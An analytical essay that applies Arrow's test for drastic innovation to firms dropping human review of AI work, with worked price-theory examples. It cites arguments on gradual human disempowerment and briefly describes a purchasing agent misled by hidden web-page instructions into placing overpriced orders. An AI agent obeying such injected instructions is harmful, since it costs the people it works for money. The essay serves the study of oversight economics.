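# Could removing human oversight be a drastic innovation in Arrow's sense?

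## Arrow's test and human oversight as a cost

In economics, a drastic innovation is a cost reduction so large that its owner can charge the price a monopolist would choose and still undercut every competitor using the old method. The idea comes from Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), a paper on whether free markets invest enough in research. A smaller cost reduction is also profitable, but competition from the old method limits the price its owner can charge.

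Removing human oversight of AI is a possible source of such a cost reduction. In some firms, AI systems now do the work and people are paid to review and approve it. A firm that managed without those people might produce more cheaply than its rivals, and if oversight made up a large enough share of total cost, the difference could be drastic in Arrow's sense. Working out how large that share must be requires some price theory.

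### Costs, demand and the monopoly price

In a hypothetical industry that prepares simple tax returns, an AI system fills in each return and a person checks it before it goes out. Preparing one more return costs a firm $10 in computing, customer support and the checker's time. This is the firm's unit cost, also called marginal cost. A fixed cost, such as the salary of a compliance officer who writes the firm's rules, does not change with the number of returns.

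Market demand is the number of tax returns that customers would buy at each price. CORE Econ's *The firm and its customers*, part of an economics textbook, derives a demand curve by ranking customers by the most that each would pay. At any price, everyone whose limit is at least that high buys. If nobody would pay more than $15 for a return and each dollar off that price brings in 200 more customers, customers buy 1,000 returns at $10. Leaving fixed costs aside, competition keeps the price at $10 because a firm would lose its customers to a rival if it charged more and lose money on each sale if it charged less.

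The market elasticity is the percentage fall in total sales when the market price rises by 1%. Here, a 1% rise from $10 is ten cents, which reduces the industry's sales from 1,000 to 980, or by 2%, so the elasticity is 2. A single firm would lose far more than 2% of its customers if it alone raised its price by ten cents. As CORE Econ explains, this is why firms with little competition can set prices well above marginal cost while others cannot.

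A sole seller who raises the price earns more on each return but sells fewer. The monopoly price is the one that gives the most profit. The table shows this price for a seller with a unit cost of $8 and for one with a unit cost of $4.

| Price | Returns sold | Profit at unit cost $8 | Profit at unit cost $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.00 | 1,200 | $1,200 | $6,000 |
| $9.50 | 1,100 | $1,650 | $6,050 |
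| $10.00 | 1,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| $11.00 | 800 | $2,400 | $5,600 |
| $11.50 | 700 | $2,450 | $5,250 |
| $12.00 | 600 | $2,400 | $4,800 |

The monopoly price is $11.50 in the first case and $9.50 in the second. With this demand curve, a fall in production cost lowers the monopoly price by half as much. A fixed cost of $500 would reduce profit by $500 at every price, so the most profitable price would not change. The monopoly price therefore depends on the checker's time but not on the compliance officer's salary.

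### Arrow's 1962 model

Arrow used the model mainly to argue that a competitive industry offers a stronger incentive to invent than a monopoly does. The model starts with a competitive industry in which every firm has the same constant unit cost, c, so the price is also c. An inventor finds a method that lowers unit cost to c′, has the exclusive right to it, and licenses it to firms for a royalty on each unit. Competition then brings the price to c′ plus the royalty. That sum cannot exceed c, because firms can always go back to the old method.

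To choose the royalty, the inventor works out what a monopolist with unit cost c′ would charge. The monopolist would expand output until marginal revenue fell to c′. Marginal revenue is the extra income from selling one more unit, after allowing for the lower price on all the others. If the cost reduction is what Arrow calls "sufficiently drastic", the resulting price is below c. The inventor then sets the royalty at that price minus c′ and collects the full monopoly profit. If the monopoly price is above c, the inventor cannot achieve it. The best available royalty is then c − c′, the whole cost saving, and the price stays at c.

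In the tax return example, if checking accounts for $2 of the $10 unit cost, an inventor who makes checking unnecessary, with no loss of accuracy, lowers the cost to $8. The monopoly price would be $11.50, but the old cost of $10 limits what customers will pay, so the inventor charges a $2 royalty and earns $2,000, and customers still pay $10. If checking accounts for $6, the unit cost falls to $4 and the monopoly price is $9.50, which is below the old cost. A royalty of $5.50 on 1,100 returns earns $6,050, slightly more than the $6,000 from keeping the price at $10, and customers save 50 cents per return. The monopoly price is exactly $10 when the new unit cost is $5, so in this market a cost reduction has to exceed half of the old unit cost to be drastic.

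Arrow shows that the inventor of a moderate improvement keeps its entire benefit, while buyers get part of the benefit of a drastic one. He tentatively concluded that markets may be biased against major inventions, since some could be worth their cost to society but unprofitable for the inventor.

An inventor who is also a producer can keep the method and sell the product directly. This version fits oversight better because one firm drops its reviewers and competes with firms that keep theirs. The arithmetic hardly changes. If the monopoly price is below c, the firm charges that price. Otherwise, it charges a limit price just under c to keep the others out.

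Everything above assumes that the method stays exclusive. Arrow wrote that the difficulty of appropriating the information "will be ignored", although he had explained earlier in the same paper how serious it is. Without legal protection, anyone who buys information can reproduce it at little or no cost. Using it in production reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. A decision to stop checking an AI system's output looks especially easy to copy, at least for rivals whose systems are reliable enough. If they all copied it, competition would bring the price down to the new cost and nobody would earn a monopoly profit, however large the saving.

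### What counts as human oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term human oversight for the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that an organisation deliberately assigns people to watch a system and step in, to reduce the risks of using it. For calculating costs, human oversight can be defined more simply as people's review, approval or sign-off of work done by AI, including their answers to an AI system's requests for help. It takes several forms, which add to a firm's costs in different ways.

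The most familiar oversight cost is checking each output. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a required approval to a gate, because nothing comes out until a person acts, even if the approval is routine. They contrast it with a switch, where the system runs by default and a person can stop or correct it. A gate requires some human time for every unit of output, while the cost of a switch depends on how many systems one person can watch. Baum and Laux reserve the legal term "human oversight" for the corrective role, but both roles count here because a firm pays for both.

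The European Union's AI Act contains an example of each. *Article 14*, the Act's rule on oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override its output and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, it also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A firm subject to that rule cannot lawfully remove the cost, however much it would save.

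In a second form of oversight, people answer an AI system's requests for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes this arrangement for its driverless taxis. A car's driving system sends a request when it needs information, a person replies, and the system can use or reject the advice. The remote staff do not watch the cars continuously, so the staff cost of a ride depends on how often the cars send requests and how long each answer takes. The total cost rises with the number of rides, but it can also fall as the driving system improves, without any decision to abolish oversight.

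Finally, firms employ standing governance staff. Gaube and colleagues describe developers who follow a system's performance over many tasks and retrain it when it drifts, and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties. Much of this is fixed cost. Cutting it would raise a firm's profit but leave the monopoly price unchanged, as with the compliance officer's salary in the example. Some costs, however, are fixed only in the short run. An audit team that inspects one output in every hundred has to grow when output does, so its time counts toward unit cost.

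None of these forms includes doing the work itself. Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer from an oversight layer, using brain scans as an example. A clinician who uses an AI tool's warnings to reach a diagnosis belongs to the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer. Job title does not determine the layer. If the AI system writes the report and a radiologist corrects it, the radiologist's time counts as oversight. The distinction keeps ordinary automation out of the calculation. A firm that replaces its radiologists with software saves on labour, but that saving does not measure what the firm would gain by no longer checking the software.

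Some jobs combine oversight with doing the work. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven driverless-car companies by the office of US Senator Edward Markey, found that remote staff generally give guidance or approvals and do not steer, brake or accelerate. Tesla, however, said that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which is doing the work. AI agents, which are software systems that carry out a task in many steps, often ask for the user's approval along the way. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this makes the same person both user and overseer, so any estimate of oversight cost has to divide that person's time between the two roles.

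### Why firms might drop oversight

The question matters beyond price theory because competition to replace people with AI could lead them to lose control of their economies and states. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any sudden seizure of power by AI. Large social systems have served human interests partly because they needed human workers and human decisions, and that need weakens as AI takes over the work. Competition speeds the process because a firm that keeps people involved is at a disadvantage against one that does not, so even reluctant firms come under pressure to follow. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

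Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, suggest why firms would cut oversight in particular. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and cannot fall nearly as fast. Eventually it becomes more profitable for an individual firm to release work unverified. Both arguments depend on a forecast of uninterrupted AI progress, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, identifies as an assumption those scenarios share.

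Some human oversight is already being removed. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that its programming agent would by default stop asking users on individual and team plans to approve each action. An automated check screens the actions instead. Users can switch back, and many still review the finished code, so the change removes only one layer of human oversight.

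The size of the cost advantage matters a great deal to the argument from competition. A firm that saves 3% by dropping oversight can take business from its rivals, but their costs still limit what it can charge. If the saving exceeds Arrow's threshold, rivals' costs no longer limit the firm's price.

### The saving required and the saving available

Removing oversight passes the test if it reduces unit cost by at least the required saving, which is the smallest percentage fall in unit cost that brings the new monopoly price down to c. The required saving depends on demand, chiefly on the market elasticity at a price of c, and was 50% in the tax-return market.

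The saving available depends on the firm's costs. Let h be the cost of human oversight per unit and r all other unit cost, so that rivals that keep oversight have a unit cost of c = h + r. The oversight share is h / (h + r). A firm that drops oversight no longer pays h, but it may make more mistakes. Let L, the added loss, be the extra expected cost per unit of errors, rework and claims. Its unit cost is then c′ = r + L, and the net saving share is

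s = (h − L) / (h + r) = (c − c′) / c.

The added loss can determine whether the innovation is drastic. Suppose checking accounts for $6 of the $10 unit cost, and dropping it adds $1.50 per return in corrections and compensation. Unit cost falls to $5.50, a net saving of 45%, although oversight made up 60% of the original cost. The monopoly price is then $10.25, which is above the rivals' cost of $10, so the innovation is not drastic.

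L need not be positive, because human overseers miss errors and sometimes introduce new ones, as Gaube and colleagues note. Where they do more harm than good, removing them saves the firm more than their wages. L includes only the losses that the firm bears, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms that release unverified work to keep the gains and pass much of the risk on to others. Liability rules and insurance therefore affect how much a firm can save by removing oversight, even when they don't change how often the AI system errs.

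## How large the saving must be

Removing human oversight is a drastic innovation if it cuts a firm's unit cost by a share greater than 1/ε, where ε is the elasticity of market demand at a price equal to rivals' unit cost. With an elasticity of 5, for example, the firm has to save more than 20% of unit cost.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a firm without oversight has a unit cost of c′ and supplies the whole market at price c. Whether it would gain by lowering its price depends on its marginal revenue, the income that one more sale would add.

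The extra buyer pays about c, but to attract that buyer the firm has to lower its price for everyone else too. If it already sells Q units, one more unit raises sales by a proportion 1/Q. With an elasticity of ε, this requires a price cut of 1/(εQ) as a proportion, or c/(εQ) in dollars. Across Q units the cut costs the firm c/ε. Marginal revenue is therefore

c − c/ε = c(1 − 1/ε).

If this exceeds c′, one more sale adds to profit and the firm wants a price below c. If it is less than c′, the firm would prefer to sell fewer units at a higher price, and only competition from its rivals prevents that. The monopoly price is therefore below c exactly when

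c(1 − 1/ε) > c′.

The net saving share s is (c − c′)/c, so c′ equals c(1 − s), and the condition becomes

s > 1/ε.

Ma, Sen and Tauman (2024), in *Optimal patent licensing*, prove the same result for the saving in dollars, which must be at least c/ε. They count an innovation as drastic even when the saving is exactly c/ε and the monopoly price equals c. Arrow's wording requires a price below c, so the two definitions differ only in that case.

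The derivation considers only small price changes around c. That is sufficient if marginal revenue falls steadily as output grows, as Arrow assumed, because profit then has a single peak. But profit may have a second peak if a much lower price would bring in a new group of customers. In the tax-return market, the elasticity at $10 is 2, and a firm that cuts its unit cost from $10 to $8 would like to charge $11.50. Suppose another 5,000 people, who now fill in their own returns, would pay up to $9 for the service. At $9 the firm would sell 6,200 returns and earn $6,200, compared with $2,450 at $11.50. The 20% saving would then be drastic, even though the elasticity at $10 is still 2 and the formula requires a 50% saving.

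### Linear and constant-elasticity demand

Two common demand curves confirm the rule. With linear demand, each extra dollar on the price reduces sales by the same number of units, until sales stop at some price a. The monopoly price is halfway between a and the seller's unit cost, at (a + c′)/2. This is below c when

c − c′ > a − c.

The saving must therefore exceed a − c, the gap between rivals' unit cost, c, and the price at which sales stop, a. On this demand curve the elasticity at c is c/(a − c), so dividing both sides by c gives s > 1/ε again.

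With constant-elasticity demand, a 1% price rise reduces sales by the same percentage, ε, at every price. If ε is greater than 1, the monopoly price is c′ multiplied by ε/(ε − 1). It falls below c when c′/c is less than 1 − 1/ε, which is the same condition. Sen and Tauman (2018), in *Patent licensing in a Cournot oligopoly*, derive the threshold for a general class of demand curves that includes both of these.

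Suppose that rivals' unit cost is 100 and that demand is linear, falling to zero at a price of 150. The elasticity of demand at a price of 100 is 2, so the required saving is 50%. A firm that saves 30 has a unit cost of 70 and a monopoly price of 110. It cannot charge that much while rivals can sell at 100, so the innovation is not drastic. A firm that saves 60 has a unit cost of 40 and a monopoly price of 95, which is below rivals' cost, so the innovation is drastic. The table compares this market with one in which the elasticity is 2 at every price.

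| Saving | New unit cost | Monopoly price, linear demand | Monopoly price, constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 110 | 140 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 40 | 95 | 80 |

The threshold is the same in both markets, but a saving above or below it leads to different prices in each. A saving of 60 lowers the price by 5% in the linear market and by 20% in the other. Provided marginal revenue is falling, an estimate of the elasticity at c is therefore enough to determine whether the innovation is drastic, but not to predict how much customers would gain.

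### The required saving at different elasticities

In the next table, rivals' unit cost is 100. The last column shows the price at which sales would fall to zero if demand were linear, which roughly indicates how price-sensitive customers would have to be.

| Market elasticity at c | Required saving: more than | New unit cost: below | Price at which linear demand stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 66.7% | 33.3 | 166.7 |
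| 2 | 50% | 50 | 150 |
| 5 | 20% | 80 | 120 |
| 10 | 10% | 90 | 110 |
| 25 | 4% | 96 | 104 |

An elasticity of 25 would make a 4% saving almost large enough to be drastic, but with linear demand it also means that a 4% price rise would end all sales. Demand would be that elastic only if customers had a very close substitute outside the market at nearly the same price.

Measuring a single firm's sales can easily produce such a high figure, because a firm that raises its price alone loses customers to its rivals. The threshold depends on total sales, so the demand studies considered later have to measure whole markets.

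If the elasticity is 1 or less, no saving is large enough. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% price rise reduces sales by only 0.5%, so the seller takes in more money while producing less. It would want to charge more than c even if production were free. A drastic innovation would have to bring unit cost below marginal revenue at a price of c, which is zero or negative in these markets. The saving would therefore have to exceed 100%, even at an elasticity of exactly 1.

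Ma and colleagues' assumptions exclude demand curves with a constant elasticity of 1 or less. On such a curve, a seller with any production cost can always earn more by raising the price, so there is no monopoly price to compare with c. In practice, customers would start to leave at some higher price, so a monopoly price would exist, but it would be above c. Demand for a document that people must buy by law might be of this kind. Dropping oversight could still be very profitable there, but the firm could never charge its monopoly price while rivals could still supply the market.

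### From gross to net saving

The threshold applies to the net saving. In terms of oversight cost h, other unit cost r and added loss L, the innovation is drastic when

(h − L) / (h + r) > 1/ε.

Oversight's share of rivals' unit cost must exceed 1/ε plus L's share of that cost. If the elasticity is 5 and added losses equal 5% of rivals' unit cost, oversight has to account for more than 25% of that cost.

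L includes only the cost of errors that oversight would have prevented. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out this calculation for software that extracts information from financial documents. The expected cost of accepting an entry unchecked is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of an error. Checking it takes a reviewer's time and still leaves some errors, so review is worthwhile only if the errors it removes would have cost more than the review. Suppose that the software gets 5% of entries wrong and that 2% are still wrong after review. Dropping review then adds three errors per hundred entries. If each costs $100, L is $3 per entry.

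In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) does similar arithmetic in minutes to judge whether an AI tool saves time. The net saving per task is the time saved on the task minus the time later spent dealing with any extra defects that escape. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. Lijo compares work done with and without the tool, but the same calculation applies to removing a reviewer.

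Removing oversight can be profitable even when errors cost far too much for it to be drastic in Arrow's sense. Suppose that rivals' unit cost is $100, of which oversight is $25, and that dropping oversight lets through three extra errors per hundred units. The firm gains from dropping it if an error costs less than about $833. But if the elasticity of demand is 5, the net saving has to exceed $20 per unit for the innovation to be drastic, so the extra errors have to cost less than $5 per unit, or about $167 each.

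Removing the check also costs the firm money if customers know that nobody has checked the work and will pay less for it. If every customer values the check at $5, the firm has to charge at least $5 less than rivals that still provide it. For Arrow's test, this has the same effect as adding $5 to L.

Customers probably differ in how much they value human review. *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (Moresi and Schwartz, 2023) models a new product that is cheaper to make than the existing one but lower in quality, with customers who differ in how much they would pay for quality. In the model, the older product keeps some buyers unless the price gap exceeds the most that any customer would pay for the extra quality. A small group that insisted on human review could therefore prevent its removal from being drastic for the market as a whole, even if most customers did not care.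 Removing it might still be drastic in a separate market made up of everyone else.

Because rivals could copy a decision to drop oversight, a lasting advantage also requires the firms to differ in some way. One firm might have a more reliable AI system, which lowers L for that firm alone. Or a contract or a mistaken belief about error rates might keep its rivals from dropping oversight too.

Lijo's model of checking suggests how reliable the system would have to be. In one example, a defect takes on average 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair, but causes 600 minutes of work if it escapes. Finding one therefore avoids 590 minutes of work. Since a minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding a defect that is present, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. To establish with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below that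 threshold, the firm would have to audit 352 drafts and find no defects.

### Fixed oversight costs

If the firm does such an audit only once, the audit is a fixed cost. Like the compliance officer's salary in the tax-return example, it does not affect the monopoly price or whether the innovation is drastic. The same is true of a large one-off investment in automated checks, although the computing those checks use for each unit counts toward c′. Moresi and Schwartz likewise calculate an innovator's gain before subtracting the fixed cost of the innovation. That cost affects whether the innovation is worth pursuing, but not whether the old method limits the innovator's price.

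Rivals' fixed costs do not relax the condition either. A rival with a compliance department needs a price above c to cover its full costs. Once it has paid for the department, though, it is better off selling slightly above c than losing the sale, even if it might not survive for long at that price.

Fixed costs can make oversight's share of a firm's budget differ from its share of unit cost. Suppose a firm produces 100,000 units a year at a unit cost of $80, of which $16 pays for review. It also spends $1.5 million on a compliance department and $500,000 on other fixed costs. Oversight accounts for $3.1 million of its $10 million budget, or 31%, but only 20% of unit cost. If the elasticity is 4, the required saving is 25% of unit cost, so anyone relying on the budget figure would wrongly conclude that removing oversight could be drastic.

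Oversight's share of the budget can also understate its share of unit cost. If the same firm spent another $10 million on software development, oversight would fall to 15.5% of its budget but remain 20% of unit cost. Calculating the oversight share therefore requires excluding fixed costs from both oversight spending and total spending.

### Removing part of the oversight

Firms can also keep reviewing some of an AI system's actions and stop reviewing the rest. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model this choice for AI agents. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, k the cost of reviewing one action and d the basic expected damage from an unreviewed action. The expected cost per action is

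T(a) = k(1 − a) + d·a(1 + βa).

The first term is the cost of review, and the second is the damage from unreviewed actions. β is how readily errors spread from one unreviewed action to others. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing hidden instructions to ignore a competitor. The agent places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

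If errors do not spread, β is zero and the cheapest policy is all or nothing. The firm should review every action if d is greater than k, and none if d is smaller. When errors do spread, leaving one more action unreviewed also makes the other unreviewed actions more dangerous. The extra damage is d(1 + 2βa), which rises with a. The firm minimises its cost by leaving actions unreviewed until this equals k, which gives

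a* = (k − d) / (2βd),

provided the answer is between 0 and 1.

In examples with β set at 1.5, Darapaneni and colleagues find that the firm should leave 8% of actions unreviewed when damage is 80% of the review cost, which agrees with the formula. When damage is one-third of the review cost, they give 78%, but the formula gives 67%, so the firm should review about a third of its actions rather than about a fifth. Their figure would be correct if damage were 30% of the review cost.

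They also write that full autonomy is not worthwhile when errors spread. But under their formula, reviewing nothing is cheapest when d/k is at most 1/(1 + 2β), which is one-quarter when β is 1.5. The next table uses that value of β and shows savings, net of damage, as percentages of the cost of reviewing every action.

| Damage as a share of review cost (d/k) | Cheapest share to leave unreviewed | Net saving at that share | Net saving with no review |
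|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 25% | 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 33.3% | 67% | 22% | 17% |
| 80% | 8% | 1% | −100% |

Multiplying these savings by the oversight share gives the saving as a share of unit cost. Suppose review makes up 60% of unit cost and the firm bears all the damage. If damage is one-third of the review cost, the cheapest mixture of reviewed and unreviewed actions removes most of the oversight and lowers unit cost by about 13%, while ending review altogether lowers it by 10%. The mixture would be drastic at any elasticity above 7.5, but ending review would require an elasticity above 10, so only the mixture would pass Arrow's test in a market with an elasticity of 8.

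With damage at 10% of the review cost, complete removal would save 45% of unit cost and would be drastic at any elasticity above about 2.2. The results are sensitive to d and β, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters. They also note that the law requires review of certain actions regardless of cost, which limits how far a firm can move toward the cheapest mixture.

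Partial review can also make sense when errors do not spread, because some outputs are more likely to be wrong than others. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a worker who reviews an AI draft only if its estimated risk of error is above a threshold. Review delays other tasks in the queue, so a draft can be safe enough to release even though a careful check might find an error in it.

Many rivals that keep oversight may therefore have already stopped reviewing their safest outputs. Their unit cost c would include only the review they still do, so h, the saving from removing it, would be smaller. L would also be larger than an estimate based on the AI system's average error rate, because the outputs still under review would be the ones most likely to contain errors.

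## Who is displaced above and below the threshold

An innovation can drive rivals out of a market without being drastic. Arrow's condition depends only on demand and on unit costs before and after the innovation. Whether rivals keep any customers also depends on how firms compete, what fixed costs they have, whether customers see the products as identical, and whether rivals can copy the saving.

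In the last section's example, rivals' unit cost is 100 and sales stop at a price of 150, so a saving must exceed 50 to be drastic. To calculate profits, suppose that each price cut of 1 adds one unit to annual sales, so that customers buy 50 units a year at a price of 100.

### Competition on price

In Bertrand competition, each firm sets a price and customers buy from the cheapest. If the firms sell identical products and each has a unit cost of 100, the price is also 100. A firm that then drops oversight and saves 30 per unit can charge a limit price just under 100 and sell all 50 units that customers buy each year, earning almost 1,500. Its rivals sell nothing, because they would lose money on every sale at that price.

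A firm with a saving of 1 would also take the whole market, although it would earn only about 50 a year. Under price competition, then, the threshold affects only what customers pay, not who makes the sales. Customers pay 95 after a saving of 60 and just under 100 after a saving of 30.

A firm that saves 30 stays below its monopoly price of 110 only because its rivals could return. A rival that has dismissed its reviewers and lost its customers may need months to start again, and in the meantime the firm could charge up to 110.

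The model also assumes that one firm can serve everybody and that customers will switch supplier for even a slightly lower price. An AI service may come close to meeting the first assumption, since adding computing power is often quicker than hiring and training staff. The second is less realistic where contracts or habit tie customers to a supplier.

### Competition on quantity

In the other standard model, by the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts until customers buy all of it. This model suits markets in which firms commit to their capacity in advance. In a duopoly, a market with two sellers, each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other produces. In the example, a firm with unit cost k whose rival produces q units therefore produces (150 − k − q)/2.

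When both firms have a unit cost of 100, each produces 16.7 units. The price is 116.7 and each firm earns 278. If one of them cuts its unit cost by 30 by dropping oversight, it raises its output to 36.7 and its rival cuts back to 6.7. The price falls to 106.7. The firm without oversight now earns 1,344 and its rival earns 44. The rival has lost most of its business but still makes a profit on each unit.

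For a saving of x, the rival's output is (50 − x)/3 and its profit is the square of that. Both reach zero at a saving of 50, which is also Arrow's threshold. The thresholds coincide because the rival produces whenever the price without it would be above 100. Without the rival, the remaining firm would charge its monopoly price, so the rival stops producing only if that price is 100 or less. Sen and Tauman prove the result for a general class of demand curves.

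| Saving | Price, competition on price | Price, competition on quantity | Rival's output, competition on quantity | Rival's profit, competition on quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 116.7 | 16.7 | 278 |
| 10 | just under 100 | 113.3 | 13.3 | 178 |
| 20 | just under 100 | 110 | 10 | 100 |
| 30 | just under 100 | 106.7 | 6.7 | 44 |
| 40 | just under 100 | 103.3 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
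| 60 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 0 |

### Exit through fixed costs

The profits in the table are before fixed costs, which a firm must also cover to stay in business. Suppose the rival in the Cournot duopoly spends 100 a year on a compliance department. It could afford this when it earned 278, but once the other firm saves more than 20, the rival earns less than 100 and does better to close.

If the saving is 30 and the rival closes, the remaining firm can charge its monopoly price of 110. The rival stays out even though its unit cost is low enough to undercut that price. If it returned, competition would lower the price to 106.7, and it would earn 44 before paying 100 for its compliance department. The remaining firm can therefore charge a monopoly price with a saving of 30, although Arrow's test requires a saving of more than 50 in this market. Customers pay more than the 106.7 they paid before the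 rival closed, but less than the original 116.7.

Fixed oversight costs do not affect the monopoly price, but here they help determine which firm survives. A firm that eliminates its compliance department along with its reviewers avoids a cost its rival still has to cover.

*Innovation, Licensing and Coopetition Under Imperfect Appropriation Regime and Market Uncertainty*, a conference paper, models this kind of exit. An entrant with a cheaper process competes on quantity with an incumbent that must pay a fixed cost, such as extra advertising, to stay in the market. The incumbent survives only if demand is strong enough. In the running example, if demand grew until the price at which sales stop reached 170, the rival would earn 178 even after the other firm saved 30, and could keep its compliance department. Firms that keep oversight may therefore last longer in a growing market than their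 costs suggest.

The paper mentions the steel industry, where mini-mills that melted scrap in electric furnaces had costs about 20% below those of the integrated steelworks they displaced. A 20% saving is drastic in Arrow's sense only if the market elasticity exceeds 5. The paper uses "drastic" more loosely, for any cost advantage that leaves the incumbent unable to operate profitably.

### Customers who prefer supervised work

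Arrow's assumption of a single, identical product fails if some customers will pay more for supervised work. Suppose that 100 customers each need one report a year, and that supervised reports cost 100 to produce and sell for 100. The extra amount they would pay for supervision is spread evenly between 0 and 60. A firm that drops oversight and produces reports for 70 each maximizes its profit by charging 85. It wins the 25 customers who value supervision at less than 15, and earns 375. If nobody cared about supervision, it could charge just under 100, serve all 100 customers and earn about 3,000.

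Even if its unit cost fell to 40, the firm would win only half of the market, at a price of 70.

An established firm may also choose to sell both versions. Moresi and Schwartz find that a monopolist can gain more from adding a cheaper, lower-quality version than an outside firm would gain from introducing it to compete with the old one, if every customer buys one version or the other and tastes for quality are evenly spread. The monopolist can raise the price of the better version because customers who give it up will buy the monopolist's cheaper one. This reverses Arrow's finding that a monopolist gains less from an innovation. An incumbent with such customers might do best by dropping oversight from its basic service and charging more for a supervised one.

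### When rivals copy

Copying changes the outcome much more than the threshold does. The next table again uses the Cournot duopoly with identical products, no fixed costs and a saving of 30.

| Firms that drop oversight | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 116.7 | 278 | 278 |
| First firm only | 106.7 | 1,344 | 44 |
| Both | 96.7 | 711 | 711 |

If the first firm keeps oversight, the second gains 1,067 by dropping it. If the first has already dropped it, the second gains 667 by doing the same. Both firms then earn more than they did at the start, so neither would benefit from a mutual promise to keep their reviewers. The same is true of a saving of 1, although the gains are much smaller. Oversight can disappear from the whole industry without any firm achieving a drastic innovation. (These profits ignore any losses that fall on other people.)

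Under price competition, a single copier brings the price down to 70, and a firm whose unit cost is still 100 sells nothing. On this reasoning, the competitive pressure that worries Kulveit and colleagues can arise even when savings are far below Arrow's threshold.

In a larger industry, copying also makes it easier to displace the firms that keep oversight. Sen and Tauman call an innovation k-drastic if k is the smallest number of adopters that would cause all the other firms to stop producing. The required saving is Arrow's threshold for a single adopter, and that threshold divided by k for each of k adopters. In the example, one firm has to save 50, but two firms only have to save 25 each, five firms 10 and ten firms 5. The adopters' combined output brings the price down to 100, and they don't earn a monopoly profit because they also compete with one another. Five firms that each save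 10 would earn 100 apiece.

A rival that copies only part of the saving may still survive. Suppose the first firm in the duopoly saves 30 and the second saves 10, perhaps by reviewing fewer of its safest outputs. The second firm then earns 178 instead of 44, which would pay for the compliance department in the earlier example.

If the rival can copy a share g of any saving x, its output is (50 − x + 2gx)/3. The rival's output falls as the saving grows if g is below one-half, and rises if g is above one-half. *Innovation, Licensing and Coopetition* finds the same turning point in its model, where more effort by the innovator improves the rival's chances of survival once the rival can imitate more than half of the result.

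### Whether the saving could be exclusive

A firm is unlikely to get a US patent on just the decision to stop reviewing. IPBiz (2013), a patent-law blog, reproduces the rule from *Richards v. Chase Elevator*, an 1895 Supreme Court case. Leaving out one element of a combination is not an invention if that element's function disappears too and the remaining elements work as before. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals described the rule as well settled in *Application of Wesley Nathaniel Karlson* (1963), where it considered whether eliminating a screen and filler tube from an earlier tank was obvious. *When is the elimination of an element or step considered obvious?* (2024), a guide to the patent examiners' manual by the consultancy BlueIron, gives the example of an anti-corrosion mixture that leaves out a component whose function nobody needed.

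Under an important exception to the 1895 rule, leaving out an element may count as an invention if the result stays the same. A firm that simply dismisses its reviewers no longer catches the errors they caught, but one that develops a way to catch the same errors without them might be able to patent that method, though not just because software now does what a person used to do. USPTO's *Supporting a Rejection Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), part of the same manual, lets examiners use the automation of a manual activity as a basis for rejecting an application as obvious, but not as an automatic rule.

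*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, lists secrecy, a head start and large complementary investments as other ways firms can keep an advantage. Secrecy could protect a firm's knowledge of when its AI system makes mistakes. Rivals can see that the firm has stopped reviewing outputs, but they cannot easily see which outputs turned out to be safe. They might need a long audit of their own to learn what a firm with years of reviewed work already has on record.

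Convincing evidence that review is unnecessary is hard to sell. Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. A firm would have to show its evidence to make a sale, so it may do better to keep the evidence and use it only for its own production.

Even modest copying costs can deter rivals under price competition. In Gilbert's example, a second firm could develop the same process but knows that competition would then lower the price to the new unit cost, so it would earn nothing and has no reason to pay for the development. If matching the first firm's saving requires an expensive audit, the first firm may therefore keep its advantage without legal protection. In the Cournot duopoly, by contrast, copying is worth 667 a year to the second firm, which would justify a substantial audit. Gilbert notes that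 the argument assumes rational firms that know whether a rival has already succeeded. A firm that expects the price to stay the same might copy anyway.

The most promising source of exclusivity is probably a more reliable AI model that a firm has built for its own use. The advantage would last until other models became equally reliable. But most firms buy their models from a developer, which can sell the same model to their competitors.

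### When a developer sells the saving

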